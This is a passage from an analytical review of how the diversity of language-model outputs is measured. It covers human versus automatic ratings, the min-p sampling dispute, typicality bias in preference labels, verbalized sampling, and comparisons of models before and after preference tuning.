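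The researchers compared DivLM with two earlier methods, DQO and DDPO, using the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Three people read five stories for each of 30 prompts and rated every set from 1 to 5 for quality and for diversity. The automatic scores come from ten stories for each of 100 prompts.

| Method | Quality (people) | Diversity (people) | Diversity reward (0 to 1) | Embedding distance (0 to 1) |
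|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQO | 4.01 | 2.82 | 0.38 | 0.135 |
| DDPO | 1.79 | 2.95 | 0.64 | 0.236 |
| DivLM | 4.02 | 3.87 | 0.71 | 0.226 |

People rated DivLM's outputs 31% higher for diversity than DDPO's, but DivLM's diversity reward was only 10.5% higher. These percentages are hard to compare because the human scale starts at 1 and the reward starts at 0. If the human scale also started at 0, the 31% would become 47%.

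Measuring how far DDPO gets from DQO's score towards DivLM's avoids this problem. DDPO gets 12% of the way in people's ratings, 79% by the diversity reward, and past DivLM by embedding distance. The scales alone therefore don't explain why the measures disagree.

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that people are reluctant to call a set of poor stories diverse. DDPO's quality score of 1.79 fits this explanation, as do Tevet and Berant's pilot experiments. But quality cannot explain why people rated DivLM more than a point higher than DQO for diversity, because they rated the two almost equally for quality.

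But DDPO's stories differed from the others in completeness as well as quality. By the automatic check, fewer than 2% of them were complete, compared with about 98% of DivLM's. Readers can't compare the endings of unfinished stories, so DDPO's sets may really have had less variety of plot. An LLM judge can still label the genre and tone of an unfinished story, and the reward would count that variety in full. About 60% of DDPO's stories also failed the check for remarks outside the story, and similar remarks in several stories could make a set look repetitive.

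People may also have weighted the reward's four components differently. DDPO did best on tone, where it slightly beat DivLM, and worst on narrative style, where it covered 40% of the distance from DQO to DivLM. Reweighting the components therefore couldn't bring its overall figure below 40%, yet in people's ratings it covered only 12% of that distance. Readers must also have been responding to something else, such as plot or quality.

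Two other explanations are less convincing. DivLM was trained to optimise the same reward that the researchers used for evaluation, which could inflate its automatic score. But inflation would make DivLM's lead larger on the automatic measure than in the human scores, and the lead was actually larger in the human scores. The difference between five stories and ten also seems too small to matter, because DivLM's diversity scores changed little between those sizes. Chance is harder to rule out because the human scores have no margins of error.

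Researchers could separate the effect of poor quality from that of missing plot by adding grammatical errors to complete, varied stories, which would lower quality without removing any events. If diversity ratings then fell, quality would be affecting them directly. Until someone runs this experiment, the DivLM study supports the quality explanation but does not establish it.

### The dispute over min-p sampling

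Human ratings of diversity were also central to a dispute over min-p, a rule for discarding improbable tokens before a model draws one. Min-p drops any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most probable token's. If the fraction is 0.1 and the top token has a probability of 80%, the cut-off is 8%. An older rule, top-p, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total, such as 90%. In *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), Nguyen and colleagues argued that min-p allows higher temperatures, and so more varied text, without incoherence. The paper was among the highest-scoring submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

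Part of the evidence was a survey of 54 people who used chatbots at least several times a week. They read sets of three short story samples from Llama 3 70B and rated each set from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity. Everyone saw the same three samples for each setting, so adding raters could give a more precise measure of how varied those three looked, but not of how varied other samples from that setting would be. The diversity question asked how different the stories felt from each other, but its scale ran from 1 ("Uninteresting") to 10 ("Diverse"), so a rater who found three different stories dull could reasonably have chosen a low number.

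In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed the published data and found that participants had also rated basic sampling, which discards no tokens. These ratings made up a third of the total, but the min-p paper had mentioned only min-p and top-p. Schaeffer (2025) reports in a blog post of the same name that the min-p team added the missing scores to a table on 15 March 2025, after peer review had ended, but did not change the paper's conclusions.

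The paper reported that min-p scored higher than top-p "across all settings". Its statistical test made one comparison using quality and diversity ratings from every setting, including a low-diversity one in which top-p kept only the top 10% of probability. In that setting, top-p's diversity scores were between 1.8 and 2.4, while min-p's were between 5.8 and 7.6. Top-p had so few tokens to choose from that its three stories would often have been nearly the same. The low scores suggest that people notice heavy repetition when they see the outputs together, but the scores are weak evidence about top-p as people normally use it.

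In the high-diversity setting, the scores were much closer. At a temperature of 1, average diversity ratings were 7.7 for min-p, 7.7 for basic sampling and 7.0 for top-p. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 tests in this setting, comparing min-p with each alternative at three temperatures for both quality and diversity. Five tests favoured min-p before correction for the number of tests. After correction, only one quality test did, and none of the six diversity tests did.

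They also counted the preferences that participants described in their own words. More people preferred basic sampling than min-p, and min-p was only slightly more popular than top-p.

The min-p team ran a second survey with new instructions and a different way of applying temperature. Participants still scored diversity, but they read one complete story per setting instead of three samples, so the score could reflect only the variety within that story. The team also told participants to penalise incoherence, because people in the first survey had overlooked it, giving 7 or 8 out of 10 to a passage containing phrases such as "water cascader down massive cavern".

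The second survey's quality and diversity scores are almost the same. Their averages differ by at most 0.75 points in 17 of the 18 combinations of temperature and sampling rule. The exception is a min-p result with 6.0 for quality and 7.8 for diversity, but Schaeffer and colleagues believe, based on the raw data, that the 7.8 should be 5.8. Incoherent stories scored close to 1 on both measures.

The diversity question in the second survey added almost no information beyond the quality question. But raters had only one story to judge from and were told to penalise incoherence, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that quality affects diversity ratings. In the first survey, where raters compared three samples, basic sampling's quality score fell from 8.0 to 6.8 as temperature rose from 1 to 3, while its diversity score fell only from 7.7 to 7.4.

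*Turning Up the Heat* still concludes that min-p improves both quality and diversity. The second survey supports a narrower claim, since one version of min-p scored 5.8 for quality at a temperature of 3, while the matching version of top-p scored 1.2. But all three methods scored higher than 5.8 at a temperature of 1, so someone who wants good, varied stories could use a lower temperature. Neither survey shows that min-p widens a model's repertoire.

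### Rare wording and rated novelty

A program can check whether a single output contains rare word sequences, but people rating that output may not find rare wording new or creative. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) introduced a creativity index based on how much of a text does not appear in a huge collection of existing writing. It presents the index as an objective alternative to asking experts what they find creative.

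Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, tested that idea with 26 professional writers. The writers read passages of about 400 words, half from New Yorker fiction and half written by language models. For each highlighted expression, they said whether it made sense on its own, whether it fitted the context and whether it was unusual or original. The researchers counted an expression as creative only if the answer to all three was yes. For the main study they used OLMo and OLMo-2, whose training data is public, so they could measure how rare each expression was in trillions of words of training text.

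Raters were more likely to find rarer expressions creative, with the odds roughly doubling for each standard deviation increase in rarity. But they still judged expressions in the rarest quarter not creative about 91% of the time. Common wording could also work well. One writer admired "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", a line made of ordinary phrases, for what it foreshadowed in the story.

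The 91% figure is high partly because the writers marked only 7% of all highlighted expressions as novel. Compared with that rate, the 9% of ratings that counted rare expressions as creative is not especially low. The figure shows that rarity is a poor substitute for a reader's judgement, but not that the two are unrelated.

For the OLMo models, rarer wording was also less likely to fit the context, a pattern that did not appear in the human writing. In a small follow-up with only five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, the odds of producing an expression that the writers found creative were about half as high for these models as for human authors. One rare expression from GPT-5, a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs", made no sense to the writer who rated it.

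Neither these ratings nor a search of the training data can show whether a model uses the same striking metaphor in every story. The expert ratings of research proposals discussed later have the same limit.

### What experience with chatbots teaches readers

Frequent chatbot users may still notice such repetition, because they remember other outputs. For example, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond One Output* that language models name invented characters "Elara Voss" so often that readers now cite the name as a sign of AI writing, although it did not appear in public records or published text before 2023. A reader who knows this may recognise the habit from a single story, but a newcomer may think the name is original.

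In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to judge whether articles were written by a person or by AI. The majority vote of five frequent chatbot users was wrong for one of 300 articles, while people who rarely used chatbots did little better than guessing. The frequent users looked for typical AI vocabulary, but also considered formality and originality.

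This result weakens the claim that people who judge single outputs cannot see repetition, since experienced readers can recognise a model's habits from one output. But identifying AI writing is different from noticing that a particular plot or idea is common, and the study did not test whether recognition lowered people's ratings of novelty. Regular use also does not guarantee careful reading. Participants in the first min-p survey were regular users too, and they still gave high marks to broken text.

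### Comparing many outputs directly

Reif and colleagues interviewed 13 researchers who used language models for open-ended tasks such as writing stories and generating data. Many sampled five to ten answers to a prompt to get a rough sense of how the answers varied. Before OpenAI offered programmatic access to ChatGPT, one participant asked her husband and a graduate student to help run prompts hundreds of times by hand.

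The researchers looked for the typical answer, how much answers varied, where they began to differ and which ones were unusual, since a rare answer could reveal a failure. But the participants had no shared definition of diversity. One asked whether stories with different plots are similar if they are all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. That depends on the purpose. The names may not matter to a novelist looking for plots, but they could spoil a dataset meant to represent many families.

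Participants also found it hard to read long lists of answers. Reif and colleagues built a tool called GROVE that combines the answers into a graph. Shared words appear once, and each answer is a path through the graph, so a common opening appears as a thick line that later branches. In one experiment, 47 crowdworkers saw pairs of answer sets generated at slightly different temperatures and chose the more diverse set in each pair. Among the 36 who completed the task with both displays, accuracy was 12 percentage points higher with the graph than with a plain list.

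The researchers counted the higher-temperature set as the more diverse. If Tevet and Berant are right that temperature mainly changes wording, the experiment shows that the graph helps people see differences in wording, which it displays directly, but not that it helps them see different ideas. In two other experiments, crowdworkers answered detailed questions, such as which name appeared most often or which prompt had produced an answer. They were more accurate with the list, by 6 percentage points in one and 10 in the other.

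### Language models as judges of diversity

Reading hundreds of answers takes time, so researchers increasingly use an LLM judge instead. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala reported about 81% agreement between GPT-4o and human annotators, but this depended on careful design. When they asked GPT-4o which of two sets was more diverse, it chose the second set 87% of the time, even though they had randomly swapped the order. So they had it score each set separately from 1 to 5, averaged five attempts, and gave it eight examples that people had already rated.

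Using five trained annotators, they tested agreement on 70 pairs of well-written sets, but not on the scrambled and nonsensical sentences. They also instructed GPT-4o not to count nonsense as diversity, so a metric that rewards scrambled text will almost inevitably disagree with GPT-4o's judgments. This rule is sensible for choosing useful answers, but it makes the judge's score a mix of diversity and quality.

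The judge can instead label single outputs, with a formula calculating diversity from the labels. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos checked the labels used for DivLM's reward on 100 stories. The judge agreed with the combined human label 83% of the time for genre, 82% for tone and 92% for narrative style. People agreed with each other at similar rates (81%, 85% and 89%). Much of the remaining disagreement may come from stories that fit more than one category.

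High agreement on labels does not guarantee agreement on diversity. In the DivLM study, the judge's labels were about as reliable as people's, but DDPO scored close to DivLM on the diversity reward, while readers judged it to be close to DQO. The labels covered genre, tone and style, and a set of stories can vary in all three while repeating the same plot.

Saakyan and colleagues found that leading LLMs were much better than chance at identifying expressions that expert writers considered novel, but had particular difficulty spotting expressions that did not fit the context. An LLM judge with this weakness could reward strange wording that a careful reader would reject, and a model trained on its scores could learn to produce more of it.

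## The preference of annotators for familiar text

A rater choosing between two single answers can favor one because its text is more familiar. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this tendency typicality bias and argue that it is a basic cause of mode collapse. Their paper, which appeared at the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, attributes the collapse to the preference data, while most earlier explanations attributed it to the training method.

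The hypothesis draws on psychological findings that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to overestimate how common something is if they can recall it easily. People also tend to rate text that is easy to read as truer and better, and to accept what they expect with less scrutiny. An annotator with these tendencies would often choose a conventional joke over an equally good but odd one.

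### Testing the bias on answers of equal correctness

Annotators may pick the more familiar answer because it is better. To separate familiarity from quality, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness separately. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating. They measured each answer's familiarity as its average log-probability per token under a base model, since base models tend to assign higher probability to conventional text.

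The researchers estimated a weight, α, for how strongly a difference in familiarity predicted which answer had the higher helpfulness rating. A value of zero would mean no bias. With Llama 3.1 405B Base as the measure of familiarity, α was 0.57 (95% interval about 0.43 to 0.71). With GLM 4.5 Base, it was 0.65 (about 0.51 to 0.79). Both estimates had a standard error of 0.07.

In the Llama estimate, an answer's chance of being rated higher rose from about 41% to 59% as its relative familiarity went from one standard deviation below average to one above. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α was 0.46 with Llama and 0.49 with GLM.

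These estimates show that familiarity predicts helpfulness ratings, but correctness is only one part of quality. If clearer or better organised answers are also easier to predict, α partly reflects real quality. Length could also raise α, because later words in a long answer have more context and are easier to predict, and raters may prefer longer answers for other reasons. The ratings measured the helpfulness of an assistant's answers, so they are indirect evidence about jokes and stories.

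A second test covered more data but had weaker controls. Five base models assigned probabilities to the preferred and rejected answers in 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. The preferred answer had the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs. The margin of error is about two points, so the lowest figure is compatible with chance. The researchers did not match these pairs for correctness, and the labels in one dataset came from GPT-4 rather than people.

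### How the bias narrows a model's choices

The effect of such a bias follows from the usual objective of preference tuning, which is the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For a given prompt, write π(y) for the tuned model's probability of answer y, π₀(y) for the starting model's, and r(y) for the reward. Training maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y)/π₀(y) ).

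The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are identical. To find the optimum, define a new distribution

G(y) = π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log( π(y)/G(y) ).

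The first term does not depend on the tuned model, and the sum is the KL divergence between π and G. The objective is therefore highest when π equals G.

Now suppose the reward combines an answer's real quality, u(y), with a bonus for familiarity: r(y) = u(y) + α log π₀(y). Since exp( (α/β) log π₀(y) ) equals π₀(y) raised to the power α/β, the optimum becomes

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp( u(y)/β ).

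Among answers of equal quality, the last factor cancels, leaving the starting distribution raised to a power greater than 1. This shifts probability from rare answers to common ones.

For example, if α is twice β, the exponent is 3. If three equally good answers start with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the cubes of those shares are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing each cube by their total gives new shares of about 78%, 17% and 5%, and the effective number of answers falls from 2.8 to 1.9. If α were zero, the shares would not change.

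The estimates from HelpSteer need to be converted before they are used in this formula, because the regression used average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 200 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token becomes about 0.003. With β at 0.1, the exponent is then 1.03, compared with 6.7 without the conversion.

An exponent of 1.03 can still have a large effect because the probabilities of whole answers differ so much. If two equally good answers differ in familiarity by one standard deviation of the differences in the HelpSteer pairs, the more familiar one gets an extra reward of about 0.35, and at the optimum its odds relative to the other are 33 times what they were before tuning. The data therefore support a potentially strong shift towards familiar text, but they do not establish the exponent of 3 in the example.

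The exponent also applies to each exact text rather than to each idea. Suppose a model expresses one idea in a single wording with a probability of 50%, and another in ten wordings with a probability of 5% each. The ideas are equally common before tuning, but an exponent of 3 raises the first idea to 99%. Stock jokes have fixed wordings, so this effect could favour them, and ChatGPT's 25 recurring jokes from 2023 fit that pattern.

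### Narrowing without biased raters

A model's repertoire can also shrink when raters have no preference for familiar text. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare any two answers, a and b, at the optimum:

log( π(a)/π(b) ) = log( π₀(a)/π₀(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) )/β.

A small difference in reward thus becomes an exponential difference in probability. With β at 0.001, a value the researchers describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one of two answers that were equally likely before training about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. This happens when training works as designed, even if the gap reflects a trivial difference in quality or an error in the reward model.

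*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) had already criticised this tendency to erase minority preferences. It proposes that, when a prompt has no single correct answer, the model should give each answer as often as people prefer it. If labellers prefer one of two answers 55% of the time, the model should give it 55% of the time, rather than 88% as in the earlier example of the standard objective.

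*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but its proof only rules out answers disappearing completely, so it is compatible with these results. The proof shows that, with the penalty, the optimum gives a probability above zero to every answer that the starting model could produce. An answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ meets this condition, but no user will ever see it, so the repertoire can still become very small in practice.

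Equal rewards should preserve the starting ratios between answers, but actual models may not be able to reach this ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this problem for tasks where each answer is either valid or invalid. Suppose a varied model gives valid answers 95% of the time and has a KL divergence of 1 from the starting model. A narrow model repeats a few safe answers, which are always valid, and has a divergence of 5. Each model's score is its proportion of valid answers minus β times its divergence. With β at 0.1, the varied model scores 0.85 and the narrow one 0.50. With β at 0.001, they score 0.949 and 0.995, so training favours the narrow model even though every valid answer earns the same reward.

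A small repertoire by itself is therefore not evidence of typicality bias. A better test would compare the relative odds of equally good answers before and after tuning. Under the ideal formula, unbiased rewards leave those odds unchanged, while typicality bias shifts them towards whichever answer was already more common. A stronger test would train one model on ordinary preference labels and another on labels corrected for familiarity. The evidence in *Verbalized Sampling* comes from preference labels and changes to prompts, so it shows that typicality bias could cause collapse, but not how much of the collapse it causes.

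Some narrowing also happens before preference tuning. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) examined short stories written by two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each stage of training. It measured how predictable the stories were by using the other family's base model to compute the probability of each token. The trained models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than the base model's for OLMo-2, and 24% to 25% less for Zephyr. Almost all of this change came with supervised fine-tuning, before the models had learned from preference labels.

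The same training hardly changed which stories the models chose. When asked which of two stories was better, no trained model was as much as one percentage point more likely than its base model to choose the more predictable one. The study had only ten writing prompts, so a rise of up to about 2.7 points on an average pair remains plausible. Models can thus learn to write more predictably without choosing predictable writing much more often. This result does not rule out typicality bias in human labels, because the study tested small models comparing two stories, not reward models or people.

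### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang, Yu and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, changes the prompt, not the model. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke.

The researchers reason that each kind of prompt has its own most likely response. A single familiar joke is the most likely response to a request for one joke, and a list of different jokes is the most likely response to a request for five. In principle, a list that gives each joke's probability could reproduce the base model's full range of jokes and how often each occurs. The researchers' proof shows that a suitable list with accurate probabilities would do this, but not that a tuned model can produce such a list.

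*BehaviorBench* (2026) compares two ways of using a model to predict how people behave in tasks such as economic games. One is to ask it many times for one person's response, and the other is to ask it once for the distribution across the population. For most general-purpose models, the stated distribution was closer to the human data. This provides some independent support for the idea that models can describe variety that they do not produce when sampled, although predicting people's choices is a different task from inventing stories.

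Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, with 30 answers for each prompt. The models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, date from 2025 or earlier. The table compares asking for one answer per request, a plain list of five, and five answers with probabilities. Embedding diversity is 100% minus the average similarity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored quality. The human ratings run from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

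| Task and measure | One answer | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems: embedding diversity | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Poems: human diversity rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Poems: quality | 61.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| Stories: embedding diversity | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories: human diversity rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Stories: quality | 59.3 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Jokes: embedding diversity | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
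| Jokes: human diversity rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Jokes: quality | 84.0 | 82.8 | 82.8 |

In the paper's main result, the method makes creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time. Compared with asking for a plain list, the gain is only 6% for jokes, 17% for stories and 20% for poems. Most of the improvement in embedding diversity therefore comes from asking for several answers together, and asking for probabilities adds less.

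Zhang, Yu and colleagues got better results with other versions of the prompt. Having the model reason before listing its answers raised the diversity of poems to 25.8 and their quality to 64.7. Asking for answers with probabilities below a threshold, such as 0.01, also increased diversity, so a user can adjust diversity by changing the threshold, without access to the model's sampling settings. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones.

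### Whether the gain is in content or wording

The human ratings for stories are useful here because the researchers told raters to judge differences in plot. Asking for probabilities raised the average rating from 2.74 to 3.06, while asking for a plain list raised it only to 2.76. This suggests asking for probabilities added some variety to the plots. But all the rated stories came from one model, DeepSeek-R1, with only 30 pairs for each method. A single person rated most of the pairs, and the published averages have no margins of error.

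For jokes, raters compared the setup and punchline, and almost all the gain came from the plain list. For poems, they compared rhythm and imagery, so a higher rating could reflect differences in style more than in subject.

The automatic measures also suggest that more than wording changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash's stories overlapped in word sequences about as much when requested separately (18.0) as when requested in lists with probabilities (18.3), but their embedding diversity rose from 21.0 to 33.4 with the lists. New names and settings could account for part of this increase.

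Clearer evidence comes from questions with a fixed set of correct answers, such as "Name a US state," because different correct answers differ in content. Across 40 questions, 100 separate requests produced an average of 10% of the correct answers. Plain lists included 64%, and lists with probabilities included 67%.

One example also shows the limits of verbalized sampling. When asked for one state at a time, Claude 4 Sonnet named California 95 times out of 100 and covered only two states. With verbalized sampling, it covered 20 states and named California five times. But those 100 answers came from five requests for 20 answers each. If each list contained 20 different states, all five lists must have contained the same 20, and a second user would have seen the same states as the first.

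Average similarity is a poor measure of this kind of repetition. Suppose a model answers six requests with the same list of five jokes. Of the 435 possible pairs among the 30 jokes, 360 contain two different jokes. If different jokes are all equally dissimilar, the collection scores 83% as high as 30 different jokes would. The gains in the table may therefore come partly from repeated lists, and measuring variety across users would require comparing the lists.

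### What the bias explains

Typicality bias could explain why raters approve of a model's outputs even when their range is narrow. Each annotator who chooses a familiar joke slightly increases its reward, without needing to see how often the model already produces it. This is consistent with the claim that people who judge single outputs cannot see repetition, but does not test it. HelpSteer's annotators rated helpfulness, not novelty, so they may have recognised the familiar answers as conventional and preferred them anyway.

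The mechanism does not explain why variety of wording would survive while variety of content shrinks, because raising each text's probability to a power above 1 should reduce both. Karouzos and colleagues found more varied wording but less varied meaning in Olmo 3's creative writing, so something else must have added the variety of wording there.

Typicality bias rewards familiar text, which by itself would discourage a model from looking varied, so it does not show that training rewards the appearance of variety. Models display more variety under verbalized sampling because the prompt asks for several answers. The experiments do not test whether any reward taught models to display variety.

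## Models compared before and after preference tuning

A bias towards familiar text should reduce variety in both wording and content. To test whether preference tuning affects the two differently, researchers need pairs of models that differ in little else. The first public argument about tuning and repetition went wrong because OpenAI had been vague about how it trained its models, which left people without such pairs to compare.

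### A dispute over random numbers

In 2022, *Mysteries of mode collapse* compared text-davinci-002 with davinci, an OpenAI base model. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that there was no single answer. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before it departed from the stock reply.

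The post at first attributed the behaviour to RLHF. It was later corrected, since OpenAI had apparently produced this model by fine-tuning on highly rated samples, but the behaviour still needed explaining. A 2023 reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. That model did not settle on 97, and across four prompts for a random number, the base model's answers were not consistently the least predictable. The reply argued that RLHF includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks. It also acknowledged contrary evidence in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, where RLHF had made the model's answer probabilities more concentrated.

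All these tests measured how evenly a model spread its probability over the next token. A commenter objected that this could miss the repetition users complained about, such as an RLHF model ending all its stories at a wedding party. Such a model may have many options for each word, so its wording varies, but they all lead to the same ending. The commenter proposed comparing whole texts by their embeddings. The person who replied had already tried this and given up because the embeddings placed similar completions far apart.

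### Early comparisons of matched models

Kirk and colleagues (2023) made one of the first controlled comparisons. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) recount in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that Kirk's team trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarise text, first with SFT and then with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in classic RLHF. PPO made the summaries less varied in both wording, measured by word sequences, and content, measured by embeddings.

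In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) compared five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on questions where wording hardly matters. One question asked for the numerical code of the colour the model most associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". Another asked which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. To imitate a population, they put a description of a different invented person before each query, or raised the temperature.

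Each simulated person gave two colours for every word. If everyone shared the same associations, colours from two people would differ about as much as two colours from one person. The diversity score measures the gap between those two differences. Human participants scored 15.8, and every model scored lower. Preference tuning lowered the score by about 0.5 on average, a small but statistically clear effect, though the Gemma models were an exception when the researchers varied the temperature. Tuned models also tended to show less variety in the similarity judgements.

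One of the five "untuned" models had already gone through some reinforcement learning, which could hide part of the effect. The study supports the idea that content narrows, but it can't show what happens to wording because colour codes have no phrasing to vary.

### Counting only the programs that work

Shypula and colleagues argue that variety has little practical value unless the outputs are usable. Their measure, effective semantic diversity, is the variety among outputs that meet a quality standard.

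Most of their evidence comes from computer programs, because a computer can check quality and content. The researchers adapted 108 problems from programming competitions by keeping the input format and removing the original goal. Given a list of numbers, for example, one program might add them up and another might sort them. Each model wrote 32 programs per task.

A program was valid if it ran without error and returned a result for every test input. Two valid programs had the same content if they returned identical results on all the inputs. By this rule, two programs that add up a list in completely different ways count as one. The formula is

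effective semantic diversity = (number of different contents among the valid outputs) / K,

where K is the number of outputs requested, including the invalid ones.

Suppose two models each produce 10 outputs. Model A gives 9 valid outputs with 6 different contents, and model B gives 4 valid outputs, all different. A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4. A programmer who asks for ten drafts and throws away the broken ones gets six ideas from A and four from B, so A is better for this purpose.

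But someone who worries that many users will get the same program should compare only the valid outputs. If A's nine valid outputs split 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 among the six contents, two of them chosen at random match 17% of the time, while B's four never match. B could also be the better choice for a very large collection. If every valid output from B kept being different, 100 requests would give about 40 different programs, whereas A might produce few beyond its six, but ten outputs are too few to tell whether this would happen.

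The same uncertainty applies to the study's finding that models with around 500 million parameters often produced the largest number of distinct programs relative to their size. Shypula and colleagues tested only 32 programs per task and note that some models may run out of new programs sooner than others.

The share of distinct contents falls as a sample grows, and models differ in how many valid outputs they produce. To compare valid outputs alone, the researchers therefore switched to the share of output pairs that differ, which does not fall as the sample grows.

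The paper defines the pairwise score in two ways for samples that still include invalid outputs. The main text counts a working program and a broken one as different, which gives A 0.87 and B 0.67. The appendix scores such a pair as zero, which gives A 0.67 and B 0.13. A leads by 0.20 under the first definition and by 0.54 under the second.

### More working programs, with more duplicates

The study covered 19 models built on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They included the Tulu models, whose developers released separate versions after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The researchers compared models of the same family and size under the same prompt. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, with anything above 0.8 conventionally considered large.

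Compared with SFT alone, reinforcement learning raised effective semantic diversity by 2.5 standard deviations and the share of valid programs by 3.2, but reduced variety of wording by 1.2 and variety of program structure by 2.4. DPO without further reinforcement learning also narrowed wording and structure, but did not significantly change effective semantic diversity. The overall pattern held in another test where every program had to return a list of whole numbers.

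Across all programs, tuning appears to do the reverse of what was claimed, making text less varied and content more varied. Among valid programs alone, however, the variety of what the programs did was 3.1 standard deviations lower after reinforcement learning, while the variety of wording and structure did not change significantly. Effective diversity still rose because the tuned models wrote enough additional working programs to outweigh the increase in duplicates.

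Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Effective diversity measures how many usable programs a fixed number of requests will produce. The comparison of valid programs shows how often two users who each receive a valid program will receive the same one.

### Stories with fresh wording and similar themes

For creative writing, Shypula and colleagues used 100 story prompts. A computer cannot run a story, so an LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each story's quality, V, and the similarity of ideas and themes in pairs of stories, Sim, both from 0 to 1. The contribution of a pair of stories g and h is

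V(g) × V(h) × (1 − Sim(g, h)),

and the effective diversity of a set is the average over sampled pairs. The table gives the results, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and the Tulu 3 models built on it. Variety of wording is the length-corrected distinct-n score for runs of four words. Dissimilarity is 1 − Sim, before any adjustment for quality.

| Model | Quality | Variety of wording | Dissimilarity | Effective diversity |
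|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.2 | 96.4 | 69.7 | 9.9 |
| SFT | 58.6 | 98.5 | 60.2 | 19.8 |
| DPO | 88.8 | 98.8 | 30.7 | 18.1 |
| PPO | 90.7 | 99.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 |

Between SFT and PPO, wording became slightly more varied while the judged dissimilarity of the stories fell by more than half, which is the pattern the claim describes. Effective diversity barely changed because the quality term, which enters the formula twice, rose by a factor of about 2.4, while dissimilarity fell by a factor of 2.4.

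In the paper's statistical tests, preference tuning raised the effective diversity of stories by 1.5 standard deviations over SFT, but the raw scores do not show such a gain. Averaged over the three versions of the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models scored 19.4 after SFT, 18.5 after DPO and 18.1 after PPO. Meta's tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter model scored only 6.0 in the setting shown in the table, below even the base model. In a smaller experiment with ten other story prompts, the gain over SFT was 0.6 standard deviations, and for brainstorming it mostly disappeared. It is safer to conclude that better quality roughly made up for narrower content.

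The rise in variety of wording also deserves some caution. Nearly every run of four words was already different before tuning, so the score had little room to rise. Some of the increase from the base model may also come from less repetition within each story. The 2023 forum reply noted that base models more often got stuck repeating the same three or four sentences, and such loops lower a distinct-n score even if the stories are otherwise unalike.

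Part of the fall in dissimilarity could come from higher quality, since an incoherent story shares few themes with any other story. The older 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 models allow a rough check, because DPO raised their quality only slightly, from 75.6 to 78.6. Their dissimilarity still fell, from 51.3 to 44.1, while variety of wording rose slightly, from 98.4 to 98.7. Higher quality therefore probably explains some of the large drop in Tulu 3, but not the direction of the change.

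### Different words in the same style

Two stories can sound alike even if they share no four-word phrase. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this similarity with embeddings designed to capture style and ignore content. They cut off each of 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker* and 330 from two collections of non-professional fiction at four points, and had four versions of OLMo 32B write five continuations from each point. The versions came from successive stages of training: base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on tasks a program can check.

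For the *New Yorker* stories, the base model's style varied about six times as much from story to story as the human writers' did. This variation fell to 0.84 times the human level after SFT and 0.49 times after DPO, and it remained at about half the human level after the final stage.

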